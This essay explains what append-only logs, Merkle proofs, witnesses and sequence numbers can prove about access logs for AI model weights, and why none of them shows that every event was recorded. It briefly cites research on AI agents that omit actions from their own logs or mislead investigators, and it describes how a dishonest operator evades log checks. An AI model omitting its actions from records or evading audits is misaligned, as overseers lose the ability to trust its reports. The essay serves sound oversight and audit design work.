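# What append-only logs prove about records, and why they cannot show that every event was recorded

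## Events, records and the two questions to ask of a log

An append-only log is a list of records that a writer can add to, but in which nobody can change or remove a record without detection. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) describes a log that starts empty and changes only by growing at its end. Its operator periodically publishes signed summaries of the contents, which readers can use to check that a given record is in the log and that older records have not changed. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The Trillian project generalises Certificate Transparency, and its design guide, *Transparent Logging*, extends the idea to arbitrary data, such as installable software packages.

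All of these checks concern records. Whether anybody wrote a record in the first place is a separate matter, and it needs some vocabulary.

An event is something that happens, such as an authority issuing a certificate or a program copying a file. A record, or entry, is what a log contains about an event. A record can describe something that never happened, and an event can happen without being recorded. The submitter, usually a program, turns events into records and sends them to the log. The log operator stores the log and signs the summaries. A company often fills both roles for its internal access log.

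An auditor checks the log afterwards, which can involve two different jobs. The first is checking the log itself. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification of Certificate Transparency version 2.0, uses "auditing" in this sense, for checks that the log's present state grew out of its earlier published states and that the operator kept its promises to publish. The second is checking the records against what they describe, as a financial auditor does when comparing the books with the stock in the warehouse. Most of the difficulty with access logs lies in this second job.

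The checks on the log itself use cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that share one, so a hash can be used to identify its input. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. (The logs discussed here arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, which makes the proofs much shorter.) But an operator who rewrites an old entry can also recompute every later hash, so the change can be detected only if someone outside the operator's control has kept an earlier hash to compare.

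### Why a developer would log access to model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, often many billions of them. Training is expensive, but running the finished model takes only the weights, suitable software and enough computing hardware. A copy works as well as the original, and whoever holds it can run the model without the usage limits and monitoring that the developer applies on its own servers. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so the developer cannot discover a theft by inspecting it.

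An access log is meant to hold one record for every time a model's weights are read or copied. After a suspected leak, investigators could use it to narrow down who had the file and when. An outside party could use it to check a developer's claim about who has had access. Servers load the weights when they start and backup programs copy them, so legitimate reads happen all the time and an alarm on every read would be useless. The log has to let whoever examines it account for each read.

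In an invented example, an access log holds seven records, numbered d0 to d6, of reads of one weight file in one week. Five come from servers loading the model, one from a team running tests and one from a backup program. Each record gives the time, the account and the machine that received the data. All seven are true, and nobody has changed them since the submitter wrote them. But somebody made an eighth copy of the file that week, and no record of it exists.

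### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if its records have not been altered since they were written. It is complete if every event of a stated kind in a stated period has a record. The access log in the example has integrity but is incomplete.

Deletion makes the distinction slightly less clear. If an insider removed d4, the log would lose its integrity, and it would also be incomplete because one read would no longer have a record. An append-only log is designed to expose this kind of deletion. The eighth copy is a different case because d7 was never written, so there was no deletion to expose.

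People who sell or run logging systems often claim both properties together. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators of AI agents commonly make, and asks for different evidence for each half. To check for tampering, an auditor compares signatures and the hash chain against a checkpoint that another party holds. To check completeness, the auditor needs a record that the agent does not write. In a constructed example, a firm's AI agent sends emails and keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes verification and contains three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Verifying the three signed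 entries again would not show which of these happened.

### How financial auditors test for missing records

Accountants have standard terms for these two questions. International Standard on Auditing 315 sets out how auditors should identify where a company's accounts may be wrong. The Australian edition, AUASB's *ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020), adopts the 2019 revision without differences. It lists six kinds of assertion that a company implicitly makes about its transactions, including occurrence and completeness. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened and belong to the company. Completeness means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded".

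Occurrence means that the event a record describes took place, while integrity means that the record has not changed since it was written. A submitter could send the access log a record of a read that never took place, and the log would preserve that false record. "Integrity" can also mean different things to auditors and cryptographers. AUASB defines the integrity of information as its "completeness, accuracy and validity", so an auditor who uses that definition and vouches for the integrity of a system's data also vouches for its completeness. A cryptographer who vouches for the integrity of a log is not claiming that the log is complete.

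Auditors test the two assertions by tracing records in opposite directions. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, uses sales to explain this to its students. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries from the sales account in the ledger and traces each one back to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order. If these documents are missing, the sale may be fictitious. To test completeness, the auditor follows a sample of customer orders forward through dispatch and invoice to the ledger, looking for any that were not recorded there.

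A sample drawn from the ledger can contain only what is in the ledger, so it will never include an omitted sale, even if the auditor checks every entry. In the running example, an auditor who confirms all seven records against the machines that received the data would get the same seven confirmations whether there were seven reads, eight or eighty.

A company that wants to look healthy has a motive to leave debts out of its accounts. According to IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2022), the Irish text of the standard on audit evidence, testing the recorded payables may be relevant if the worry is that the company has overstated what it owes. If the worry is understatement, the same test "would not be relevant". The auditor should look instead where an unrecorded debt would show up, such as in payments made after the period, unpaid invoices, suppliers' own statements, and reports of goods received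 that match no invoice. Someone who copies weights in secret likewise wants the copying left out of the access log, so the log's auditor also has to start with evidence from elsewhere.

The AUASB text of ISA 330, on how auditors respond to risks, puts the method in general form: for completeness, select from items that one would expect to find in the accounts, and investigate whether they are there. (The international board that writes these standards, IAASB (2026), proposed revisions of ISA 330 and ISA 500 in August 2026, so the wording may change. The logic of sampling will not.)

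For the weight file, a test in this direction would start from outside evidence, such as the machines that hold a copy or measurements of the data that left the storage system, and look for a record to match each item. It can detect a missing record only if the outside source contains evidence of the event. Businesses often have such sources for their purchases, because suppliers keep their own books and want to be paid, but copying a file involves no supplier. Zhao makes a similar point about AI agents, noting that the agent writes the log and that, by default, nothing else records each action.

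### Completeness needs a stated scope

Nobody can check whether a log is missing records until someone has specified which events should produce them. Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, work this out for records of actions that software carries out on request. They start from the point that a verifier may authenticate every available record and still have no grounds to call the account complete. A missing record is also not necessarily an omission. For example, if the system refused a request, no record of a result was due.

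To check completeness, a verifier needs a list of the records due, derived from rules fixed in advance and from what triggered each duty to record. The verifier also needs grounds to believe that the list is complete. A list compiled from the records that arrived does not qualify, because it omits any that are missing. An auditor cannot draw a completeness sample from the ledger for much the same reason. With a suitable list, the verifier can reach one of three results: complete within the stated scope, incomplete, or, as is often the case, unknown. Failing to find a record in one search does not show that it is absent, unless the search covered every place it could be.

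A claim that every access to a model's weights was recorded needs to define which kinds of access it covers. A server that loads the we file into memory has read it, but a person who then copies the weights from the server's memory has obtained them without reading the file. Someone who copies last night's backup has also obtained them without reading the original file. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to have recorded every read of the file on its main storage system, even if people had copied the weights from server memory and from the backup. This narrower claim is easier to check than one covering every copy, but it is less useful to anyone worried about theft.

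### Three properties that share a name

Writers on logs use "completeness" for three different properties, so a reader can easily mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

A query can miss records that the log contains. Suppose an investigator asks the access log for all reads by one account and receives d1 and d4, but the log also holds d5 from the same account. The two returned records pass every check. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for receipts of AI agents' actions, describes an operator that returns ten receipts when twenty exist. The operator may be dishonest, or the search index may lack entries that the log contains. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency, finds a similar gap when a log stores the hash of a database. A user who downloads the whole database can check that it is the right one, but the hash does not guarantee the result of a single query. Eijdenberg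 and colleagues consider it impractical to prove from a plain log that a value is absent. They offer a different structure, the verifiable map, in which each key has a fixed place and a reader can efficiently check that the place is empty. A reader of a plain log can also download every entry, confirm that together they produce the signed summary, and search them directly, which is easy with only seven records.

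Another property is that the operator publishes everything it has accepted. A Certificate Transparency log responds to a submission with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time. Anyone who has seen the SCT can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and Laurie and colleagues treat a failure to supply it as evidence that the log has operated incorrectly. If the operator of the access log had signed such a promise for an eighth read and then published only seven records, the submitter could use the promise to show that a record was missing.

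The remaining property is that every event was submitted to the log. From here on, "completeness" means only this. For certificates, Laurie and colleagues say only that they expect public certificate authorities to submit what they issue, and they rely on browsers to motivate this by refusing unlogged certificates. Anyone else may submit a certificate too. According to the Trillian guide, one benefit of open submission is that it reassures readers that nobody filtered the material before it reached the log. That reassurance depends on other people having the material. A certificate is useful only when a website shows it to visitors, and any visitor can submit it to a log. But the people who made the eighth copy of the weights may be the only ones who know about it.

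If the operator withholds a record from a query, the signed summary still covers that record, and if the operator breaks a signed promise, someone still holds the signature. The eighth copy left no such evidence, because the seven records, their hashes and the signatures over them are the same as they would have been if nobody had made that copy.

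## What inclusion and consistency proofs establish

A hash chain can expose changes to old records if someone outside has kept an earlier hash. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the records, the hash after record n is Cₙ = HASH(Cₙ₋₁ || Xₙ), where || means joining two strings end to end. To confirm that an old record belongs to the chain ending in today's hash, a reader has to recompute every link from that record onwards, using data from every later record. For a log of 80 million records, Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their own design arranges the hashes in a tree, and its proofs take about 3 kilobytes. They consider chains suitable only for small logs, or for auditors who receive every record anyway.

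### Building the tree

The tree that Laurie and colleagues specify for Certificate Transparency is essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's, except in how it treats lists that do not fill the tree. It needs two formulas:

```
leaf hash = HASH(0x00 || record)
node hash = HASH(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
```

The operator hashes every record with the first formula, then uses the second to join neighbouring hashes until only one is left, the root hash. The operator signs the root hash together with the number of records to produce a tree head.

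The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 ensure that the hash input for a record always starts differently from the hash input for a node. Without them, a node hash would be the hash of a 64-byte string made of two 32-byte hashes. An operator could present those 64 bytes as a record, and it would pass an inclusion check although nobody had submitted it. Laurie and colleagues say the tree needs this distinction for second-preimage resistance, which here means that nobody can take one list of records and find a different list with the same root.

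To split a list of any length, the rule gives the left part the largest power of two smaller than the length and the right part the rest, then splits each part the same way. The example access log has seven records, so four go left and three go right, and the three split into two and one. In the drawing below, the digits in each label show which records the hash covers.

```
                root
            /          \
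      h0123               h456
     /     \             /   \
  h01       h23       h45     h6
 /  \      /  \      /  \     |
h0   h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   |
|    |    |    |    |    |    |
d0   d1   d2   d3   d4   d5   d6
```

The number of records determines the shape of the tree. Blocks fill from the left, and the hash of a full block never changes. When next week's first read adds a record d7, h0123 will stay the same 32 bytes.

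### Checking that a record is in the log

Suppose an investigator has a copy of d3, the fourth record, and the tree head for size 7. To prove that d3 is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: h2, h01 and h456. The investigator then works upwards:

```
h3    = HASH(0x00 || d3)
h23   = HASH(0x01 || h2    || h3)
h0123 = HASH(0x01 || h01   || h23)
root  = HASH(0x01 || h0123 || h456)
```

If the last line equals the root hash in the tree head, the proof is valid. The investigator can check this without seeing any of the other six records. The record's position and the size of the log determine which hash goes on the left at each step, so the proof also establishes d3's position in the log.

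A proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds one level. For a log of a million records, a proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Hashing also takes the operator little time. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, signing took 83% of the time needed to add a record.

### Checking that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to a single tree head. A reader who has seen an earlier tree head can use a consistency proof between the two to check that the operator has not rewritten the log since then.

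Suppose the auditor saved a tree head midweek, when the log held four records and its root hash was h0123. By the end of the week, the log holds seven records and has a new tree head. The operator sends one hash, h456, and the auditor computes HASH(0x01 || h0123 || h456), using the saved value for h0123. If the result equals the new root, the log still begins with the same four records in the same order.

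One hash is enough here because the four old records form a complete block, whose hash appears unchanged in the new tree. Three records do not form a complete block, so the proof from size 3 to size 7 needs four hashes: h2, h3, h01 and h456. The auditor uses them in two calculations. Joining h01 and h2 must give the old root. Joining h2 and h3, then adding h01 on the left, then h456 on the right, must give the new root. Because both calculations use h01 and h2, the two trees must agree on the first three records. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of one hash more than the number of levels, so a proof for a million records needs at most 21 hashes.

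### What fails when someone changes an old record

A careless insider might edit the text of d1 in storage without changing the hashes. The inclusion proof for d1 then fails, because the edited text no longer hashes to h1. Eijdenberg and colleagues point out that a reader who fetches the record without checking the proof would not notice the edit.

A careful operator who changes the account name in d1 would also recompute h1, h01, h0123 and the root, and sign a new tree head. The edited record then has a valid inclusion proof. But the auditor still has the old h0123. Using it in the consistency check gives a root that differs from the one the operator signed, and the operator cannot find a replacement for h456 that makes the two roots match.

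If the operator removes d1 instead, all later records move up one place. The first four records are then d0, d2, d3 and d4, whose combined hash differs from the one the auditor saved, so the consistency proof fails again. It also fails if the operator swaps d1 and d2, because the order in which hashes are joined affects the result. Inclusion proofs do not reliably detect moved records, because d1 would have a valid proof in its new position and only a reader who remembered the old position would notice the move.

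These proofs protect only the four records that the saved tree head covers. If the operator edits d5 before anyone outside has seen a tree head that includes it, the consistency check from size 4 to size 7 still passes.

### The exact guarantees and their assumptions

An inclusion proof shows that a given string of bytes is the record at a given position in the list under one tree head. A consistency proof shows that the list under an older tree head is the unchanged beginning of the list under a newer one.

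Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, turned these claims into theorems about a dishonest log operator. Such an operator cannot:

- present two different lists of records for the same tree head;
- present a list for a tree head together with a valid inclusion proof, under that same tree head, for a record missing from the list;
- present two lists and a valid consistency proof between their tree heads when the first list is not the beginning of the second.

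These three guarantees depend on the hash function being collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The security proofs show that any method for breaking one of the guarantees would also yield a collision, with only a modest amount of extra computing. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, for which researchers produced a collision in 2017. A log built today would use SHA-256 or something stronger.

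The theorems apply only to lists that somebody has checked against the tree heads. A dishonest operator can sign any 32 bytes and call them a root hash, so a reader who holds only tree heads depends on someone having downloaded the records and rebuilt the tree. Dowling and colleagues note that Crosby's earlier proofs assumed an actual list behind every root. Their own proofs do not need this assumption.

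Readers also need the operator's genuine public key to check signatures and a trustworthy copy of an earlier tree head to check consistency. A tree head fetched from the operator today cannot show whether the operator rewrote the log before then.

Dowling and colleagues treat records as strings without meaning, so their theorems don't show whether a record is true. They also leave out threats in which somebody fails to act, such as an operator who breaks a signed promise to add a record. They write that cryptography cannot prevent this.

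### Split views

A dishonest operator can keep two logs. Suppose the operator of the access log wants to hide d4, the test team's read, from a regulator but keep it in the log that the company's investigators use. The operator builds two trees that share d0 to d3 and differ after that, and signs tree heads for both. The regulator gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs from one tree, and the investigators get them from the other. Each reader's consistency checks compare the log only with what that reader saw before, as Treitz and Künnemann (2026) explain in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*.

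Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats the auditing in their specification, and conclude that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party unless another mechanism deals with it. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries*, call such forks unavoidable when the server is malicious. However, a fork is hard to undo, because once the regulator and the investigators have tree heads for lists that differ at the fifth record, no later list can begin with both. The operator has to maintain two logs forever to satisfy both groups' consistency checks, and the groups will discover the fork if they ever compare tree heads.

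In gossip protocols, readers exchange the tree heads they have received. If two tree heads from one log have the same size but different roots, the operator's signatures on them prove its misconduct to anyone who checks. If the sizes differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between them. Crosby and Wallach want the parties who submit records to pass each signed hash to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor should check each hash. Publishing the hashes publicly would also work. *Fortress* (2026) describes gossip and a trusted public bulletin board as the typical approaches, and proposes replacing both with the existing social connections between a system's users.

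For an access log with a handful of readers, gossip could be as simple as a weekly email in which the regulator and the company's investigators compare tree heads. This would reveal two versions of the log, but not a record missing from both, because the tree heads would then match. Treitz and Künnemann analysed Certificate Transparency with an automated prover and found that adding gossip did not remove the need to assume an honest log.

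### Witnesses

If readers compare tree heads only after relying on them, they can act on a false view before the comparison exposes it. Witnesses let readers require the comparison first. A witness is an outside party that checks each new tree head against the last one it saw from the same log, and signs the new one if the two are consistent. Readers then reject tree heads that lack enough witness signatures.

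C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a shared specification for such services, sets out the steps. The operator sends the new tree head, the size of the old one and a consistency proof. The witness verifies the operator's signature, confirms that the old size matches the last tree head it signed for this log, and checks the proof. If the old and new sizes are equal, the roots must be equal too. The witness then stores the new tree head before it returns a signature with a timestamp. It must compare the sizes and store the tree head as one indivisible step. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could leave it with the smaller tree head stored, and the operator could later get a signature for a log that had lost the records between the two sizes.

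A witness does little work because it keeps only one tree head per log and never reads the records, so its signature does not vouch for their contents. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness could not tell whether the software listed in a firmware log was legitimate. One witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but it takes several to show that everyone sees the same log. This is because a witness can vouch only that nobody has shown it a split view, as a contributor explains on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds transparency logs. A witness's first signature for a log establishes even less, because the witness has no earlier tree head to compare.

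In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda sets up a public directory of encryption keys with three witnesses and requires signatures from any two of them on each tree head. Two conflicting tree heads would need four signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness will not do. Valsorda writes that the protection holds unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log, but in this setup one dishonest witness is enough, because it could sign both versions while each of the honest ones saw only one. Larger groups with higher thresholds protect against more dishonest witnesses. Low thresholds cause problems even when all witnesses are honest. If users accept tree heads with three signatures out of ten, Valsorda notes, the people who inspect the log's contents need to see at least eight, because only then must the two sets of witnesses overlap.

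Public witnessing is still at an early stage. Transparency.dev counted 15 dedicated witness devices, held by custodians around the world and all overseen by one Google team, TrustFabric. That team also runs witnesses on ordinary servers, but Transparency.dev lists only the staging ones as running and the production service as still in preparation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists that operator's testing and staging witnesses as running and its production witness as under construction.

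An operator can also hide the newest records from readers without forking the log, by serving a tree head that is genuine but old. Valsorda's first version of the directory had this weakness, and about 15 lines of code to check the timestamps on witness signatures fixed it. The C2SP protocol still lists as unfinished the question of how people who inspect a log can be sure their view is as recent as its users'.

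### Cutting off the latest records

Truncation means deleting records from the end of a log. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, consider it a realistic attack because an intruder wants to delete the latest records, which describe the break-in. A hash chain does not reveal truncation, since each hash covers only what came before and the shortened chain is still valid.

*Audit chain tip anchor*, a design note for an add-on to the web publishing system TYPO3, shows how easily records can be deleted from a hash-chained log without detection. The add-on kept its audit log in a database table. After a single command deleted every row numbered above 4711, the remaining log still passed every check. An emptied table passed too. A counter in the same table would not have helped, because it would have disappeared along with the rows.

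A Merkle tree has the same weakness. In the access log, suppose the auditor holds the tree head for size 4 and nobody outside has seen a later one. The operator deletes d5 and d6 and signs a tree head for the remaining five records. The consistency proof from size 4 to size 5, the single hash h4, is valid. If a witness had already signed the tree head for size 7, it would refuse the smaller log. Adding two new records to bring the size back to seven would not help the operator, because the roots would not match.

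A record is therefore exposed to truncation from when it enters the log until someone outside receives a tree head that covers it. An operator who publishes tree heads once a day leaves up to a day's records exposed. Valsorda's directory publishes as often as once a second when there are new entries, and collecting the witness signatures adds less than a second.

Some designs defend against truncation on the logging machine itself. Ma and Tsudik combine the signatures on all records into one and erase the originals, so an intruder who deletes the last records has no valid signature for the rest. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored an unencrypted integrity tag (a short keyed checksum) beside each record, so an intruder could delete the recent records and put an old tag back as the current one. Their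 own system, Nitro, encrypts its stored tags. Ma and Tsudik's design and Nitro both replace the secret key after each record, so an intruder who takes over the machine cannot reconstruct earlier keys. Both assume that the machine followed the protocol until the break-in. A dishonest operator could keep copies of all the keys from the start, so readers of that operator's log still need tree heads held elsewhere.

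### Whom the definition of a tamper-evident log trusts

Crosby and Wallach built their definition for the harder case, in which the operator may be dishonest from the beginning. It has three roles. Clients, the submitters, create events and send them to the log. The logger, which is never trusted, stores the log and signs a new hash after each addition. Auditors check the logger's proofs, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible.

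The log counts as tamper-evident if valid proofs can never contradict each other. More exactly, if a valid consistency proof links an older signed hash of the log to a newer one, then for any position the older hash covers, the logger must be unable to prove one record under the older hash and a different record under the newer one.

Inclusion and consistency proofs expose tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach argue that if the logger knows no auditor will ever check a particular signed hash, it can tamper freely with the records that depend on that hash, and the log is by definition no longer tamper-evident. Every signed hash must therefore have some chance of being audited. If auditors pick hashes at random, a logger that tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught.

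Clients need to be trusted only while they are inserting an event, which includes passing the signed hash they receive to the auditors. If they later turn dishonest, and even if they conspire with the logger, they still cannot hide or alter what they inserted. The design does not prevent a malicious client from inserting garbage. Crosby and Wallach open their paper with insiders who may want "to perform unlogged activities or tamper with the recorded history". Their definition covers tampering but relies on clients to log their activities, because both kinds of proof start from an event that a client has already sent.

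## Why an omitted event leaves no trace in the log

Inclusion and consistency proofs both take records as input. Two possible versions of the week in the running example show what this means for an event without a record. In World A, programs and people read the weight file seven times, and the submitter recorded every read. In World B, the same seven reads produced the same seven records, but somebody also read the file an eighth time to copy it, and the submitter did not record it.

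```
World A:  7 reads  ->  d0 ... d6  ->  root R, size 7
World B:  8 reads  ->  d0 ... d6  ->  root R, size 7
```

An auditor who has only the log wants to know which of these weeks took place.

1. The records d0 to d6 contain the same bytes in both worlds.
2. The operator computes the root hash from the records and nothing else, so the root is the same too.
3. The tree heads cover the same roots and sizes, and every inclusion or consistency proof is a calculation on the same records. These also match.
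4. Any test that reads only the log therefore has the same input in both worlds and gives the same answer.
5. If the answer is "complete", it is wrong in World B. If it is "incomplete", it is wrong in World A. The only answer that is never wrong is that the log does not settle the question.

A better hash function would not reveal an omitted event. The theorems of Dowling and colleagues rule out two different lists under one tree head, but here there is only one list. A test that involves chance, such as checking records at random, has the same probability of each answer whether the event was omitted or never happened. A cleverer reader could not tell the difference either, because the seven records are the same in both cases.

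The argument holds as long as it is possible to make the eighth copy without changing any of the other records. A careless thief might slow down the backup program, so that d6 has an odd time, and an investigator might notice, but an auditor cannot count on such clues.

### A proof for any set of records

Zhao proves a general version of this for claims about AI agents, such as the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent. In the model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. A "world" is any history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions.

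The auditor applies a rule to some of the records to classify a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it classifies a claim as supported only when the claim is true, and as contradicted only when the claim is false.

Lemma 1 applies when a claim is true in one world and false in another, but a sound rule receives the same records in both. The rule must then return "undecidable" in both worlds, for the reason given in step 5.

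Corollary 1 extends this to every world. If, in every world, one more violating action could have taken place without changing the independent records that the rule reads, then a sound rule never returns "supported". In a world where the claim is false, "supported" would be wrong. In a world where the claim is true, one more violating action, which the audited party leaves out of its own records, would make the claim false without changing any record the rule reads, so Lemma 1 applies.

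The claim being audited is that the access log records every read of the weight file, but the audited company's own submitter writes that log. An auditor who reads only the log cannot rule out that the company omitted a read, so no sound rule can declare the log complete.

Corollary 3 adds that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the submitted entries do not reveal an omitted action, because the omission changes neither the entries nor the checkpoints, and all of them still verify. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from an experiment in which a hash chain verified on all 28 records that the researchers had made an agent's control software falsify while it ran.

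### Why a claim is easier to refute than to support

Zhao also proves that a single exception can be enough to contradict a claim. In one example, an agent sends emails a and b with valid approvals and email c without one, and leaves c out of its log. A mail gateway records c, which shows that the agent sent it but not that the email lacked approval. If a complete and independent log of approvals contains none that covers c, the claim that every email had approval is false.

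Suppose a storage gateway outside the submitter's control recorded a read of the weight file at 03:12 on Thursday, and none of the seven records in the access log matches it. The auditor can then conclude that the log is incomplete without knowing anything about the rest of the week. To support the claim that the log is complete, the auditor needs evidence that would have exposed an eighth copy made at any time and by any route the claim covers. Matching all seven records to the gateway's records is not enough if someone could have read the file without using the gateway. Zhao therefore describes the corollaries as giving necessary conditions only, and names a gateway that no action can bypass as one of the further requirements for supporting the claim.

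Refuting a claim can also be difficult, because the outside record must identify the action. In Zhao's constructed email case, the gateway showed four emails and the agent's log showed three. The fourth came from a shared account, so the two records could not establish whether the agent had sent it.

### What the proof assumes

Zhao assumes that submitters do not write false records and that gateways do not make mistakes, which makes the auditor's job easier than it often is. Dropping these assumptions would weaken the result about single exceptions, which relies on the recorded action having taken place. An auditor still could not establish that the log is complete, because the proofs of Corollaries 1 and 3 require only that the audited party can leave something out.

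A sound rule must never be wrong, which is a stricter standard than financial auditors use. Zhao leaves aside sampling and materiality, the accountants' term for whether an error is large enough to matter. An auditor might accept "probably complete", but if a secret copy has no effect on the other records, they cannot support even that conclusion. Those records are just as likely in World B as in World A, so reading them gives no reason to favour either. Any confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of the staff, the machines and the routes to the file. "Undecidable" does not mean that an omission is likely, because a company with honest staff and a well-built recorder gets the same result from its log alone as a company hiding a theft.

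The argument depends most on the assumption that an unrecorded violation is always possible, which some systems are designed to prevent. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls a log complete "by construction" if no action of a designated kind can take effect before its entry is committed. Telling an agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement, since a bug or a compromised operator could skip the entry. If every route to the weights met it, World B could not occur. The auditor would have to examine the system to establish that, because the seven records can look exactly the same with or without this safeguard.

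### More witnesses, outside counts and proofs of absence

If the company recruited ten more witnesses for its log, they would all sign the same tree heads in both worlds, and Corollary 3 already covers such checkpoints. Someone who watched the storage system could detect the eighth copy, but they would be acting as an independent writer, not as a witness to the log.

An outside count has the same limitation. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening the genetic work of AI agents, the verifier can detect truncation by checking the log against a hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. If the stored count were nine and the log held seven records, the auditor would know that two had been removed. But the stored count is seven in both World A and World B, so it cannot show the auditor which world is the real one.

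Some structures can prove that the log has no record for a particular moment. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a hash tree for the logs of smart devices in which every possible timestamp has its own leaf. In the paper's example, each tree covers one hour at millisecond resolution. This takes 22-bit timestamps, which allow for about 4.2 million leaves, nearly all of them empty. The bits of the timestamp give the path down from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and an empty leaf contains the hash of an empty value. An investigator could therefore check against the published root that the leaf for a given millisecond is empty.

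That leaf is empty in World A because nobody was reading the file, and in World B because the submitter sent nothing when someone was reading it. Under Wu and Zhang's rule for such cases, an assessor may not infer from a missing record that the event that should have triggered it did not happen.

A proof of absence becomes useful once other evidence shows that a read took place. If the storage gateway recorded a read at 03:12 and the access log provably contains nothing for that time, then the log omitted the read. The search would have to cover thousands of leaves, because Koisser and Sadeghi assume that clocks can differ by seconds, and each second takes up a thousand leaves.

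### Sequence numbers

Record positions in the access log never have a gap, because the log assigns them as records arrive. If events are numbered earlier, a record lost on the way to the log can leave a gap in those numbers. Suppose the storage gateway numbers every read it handles and passes the details to the submitter, which drops the record of read 5. The gateway's numbers in the log then jump from 4 to 6.

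Wu and Zhang discuss RFC 5848, an internet standard for signed system messages that uses sequence numbers to detect messages lost in transit. They point out that the standard does not specify which events must produce a message. If somebody made an eighth copy without going through the gateway, that copy never received a number, so the log runs from 1 to 7 without a gap, just as it would if only seven copies had been made.

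*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes using sequence numbers in an architecture for investigating groups of AI agents. It assumes that the agents may anticipate an investigation and try to mislead it, so it places the recorders outside their control. The recorders capture calls to models and tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers the entries for its own channel and links them in a hash chain, and the system continuously publishes root hashes to a transparency log. If an entry goes missing, the gap in the numbers can trigger an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives on the same channel, but not before.

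Sardianos and colleagues say that their design proves completeness as well as integrity, but only for the channels that the recorders monitor. An action through any other channel "leaves no discontinuity to expose", so anyone who wants to claim completeness must first list the channels without a recorder. The design requires the deployer to sign and publish lists of the monitored channels and the known unmonitored ones before the system starts. Investigators can then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody had arranged to collect. A channel that the deployer has overlooked will be on neither list. For example, numbering each read of the weights through the gateway cannot reveal that someone copied them from last night's backup, which is a separate channel.

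The numbers also depend on an honest recorder. A dishonest one could ignore the eighth copy and give the next number to the next read. According to Sardianos and colleagues, no design can defeat a dishonest recorder within a single organisation's systems. At most, a design can make the recorder's omissions conflict with records that other organisations hold.

### Heartbeats

If an access log contains no records for Thursday night, either nobody read the file or somebody switched off the recorder. Heartbeats, which are entries the recorder sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, can help distinguish these cases. A missing heartbeat shows that something stopped the recorder or cut its connection.

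Koisser and Sadeghi's design has a similar mechanism. At the start of each hour, a device sends a random value to a trusted outside party, the notary. The device hashes each new log entry together with the current value, then overwrites that value with the result. At the end of the hour, it sends the notary the final value. An intruder who takes over the device and deletes unsent entries cannot compute a final value that fits the shortened log, because the device has already overwritten the earlier values. Blocking all messages does not help either, since the notary expects a valid final value.

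This protects records that the device has already made. But someone who copies the weights by a route the recorder does not monitor has no reason to interfere with the recorder. The heartbeats for 03:00 and 04:00 arrive on time in both worlds, and the log in World B has no entry for the copy made at 03:12.

### Records written after a break-in

An intruder who controls the recording machine can keep the heartbeats going and omit only their own reads. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes an early system for logs on machines that an attacker might take over. Under this system, the attacker cannot read entries made before the takeover, and cannot change or destroy them without detection.

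*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of the paper, describes a machine that replaces its secret key after each entry, as in Ma and Tsudik's later design. An attacker who breaks in can still delete old entries but cannot forge valid replacements. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting key and will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate. The one exception is the latest entry, which has no protection if the attacker breaks in before the machine has replaced the key used for it.

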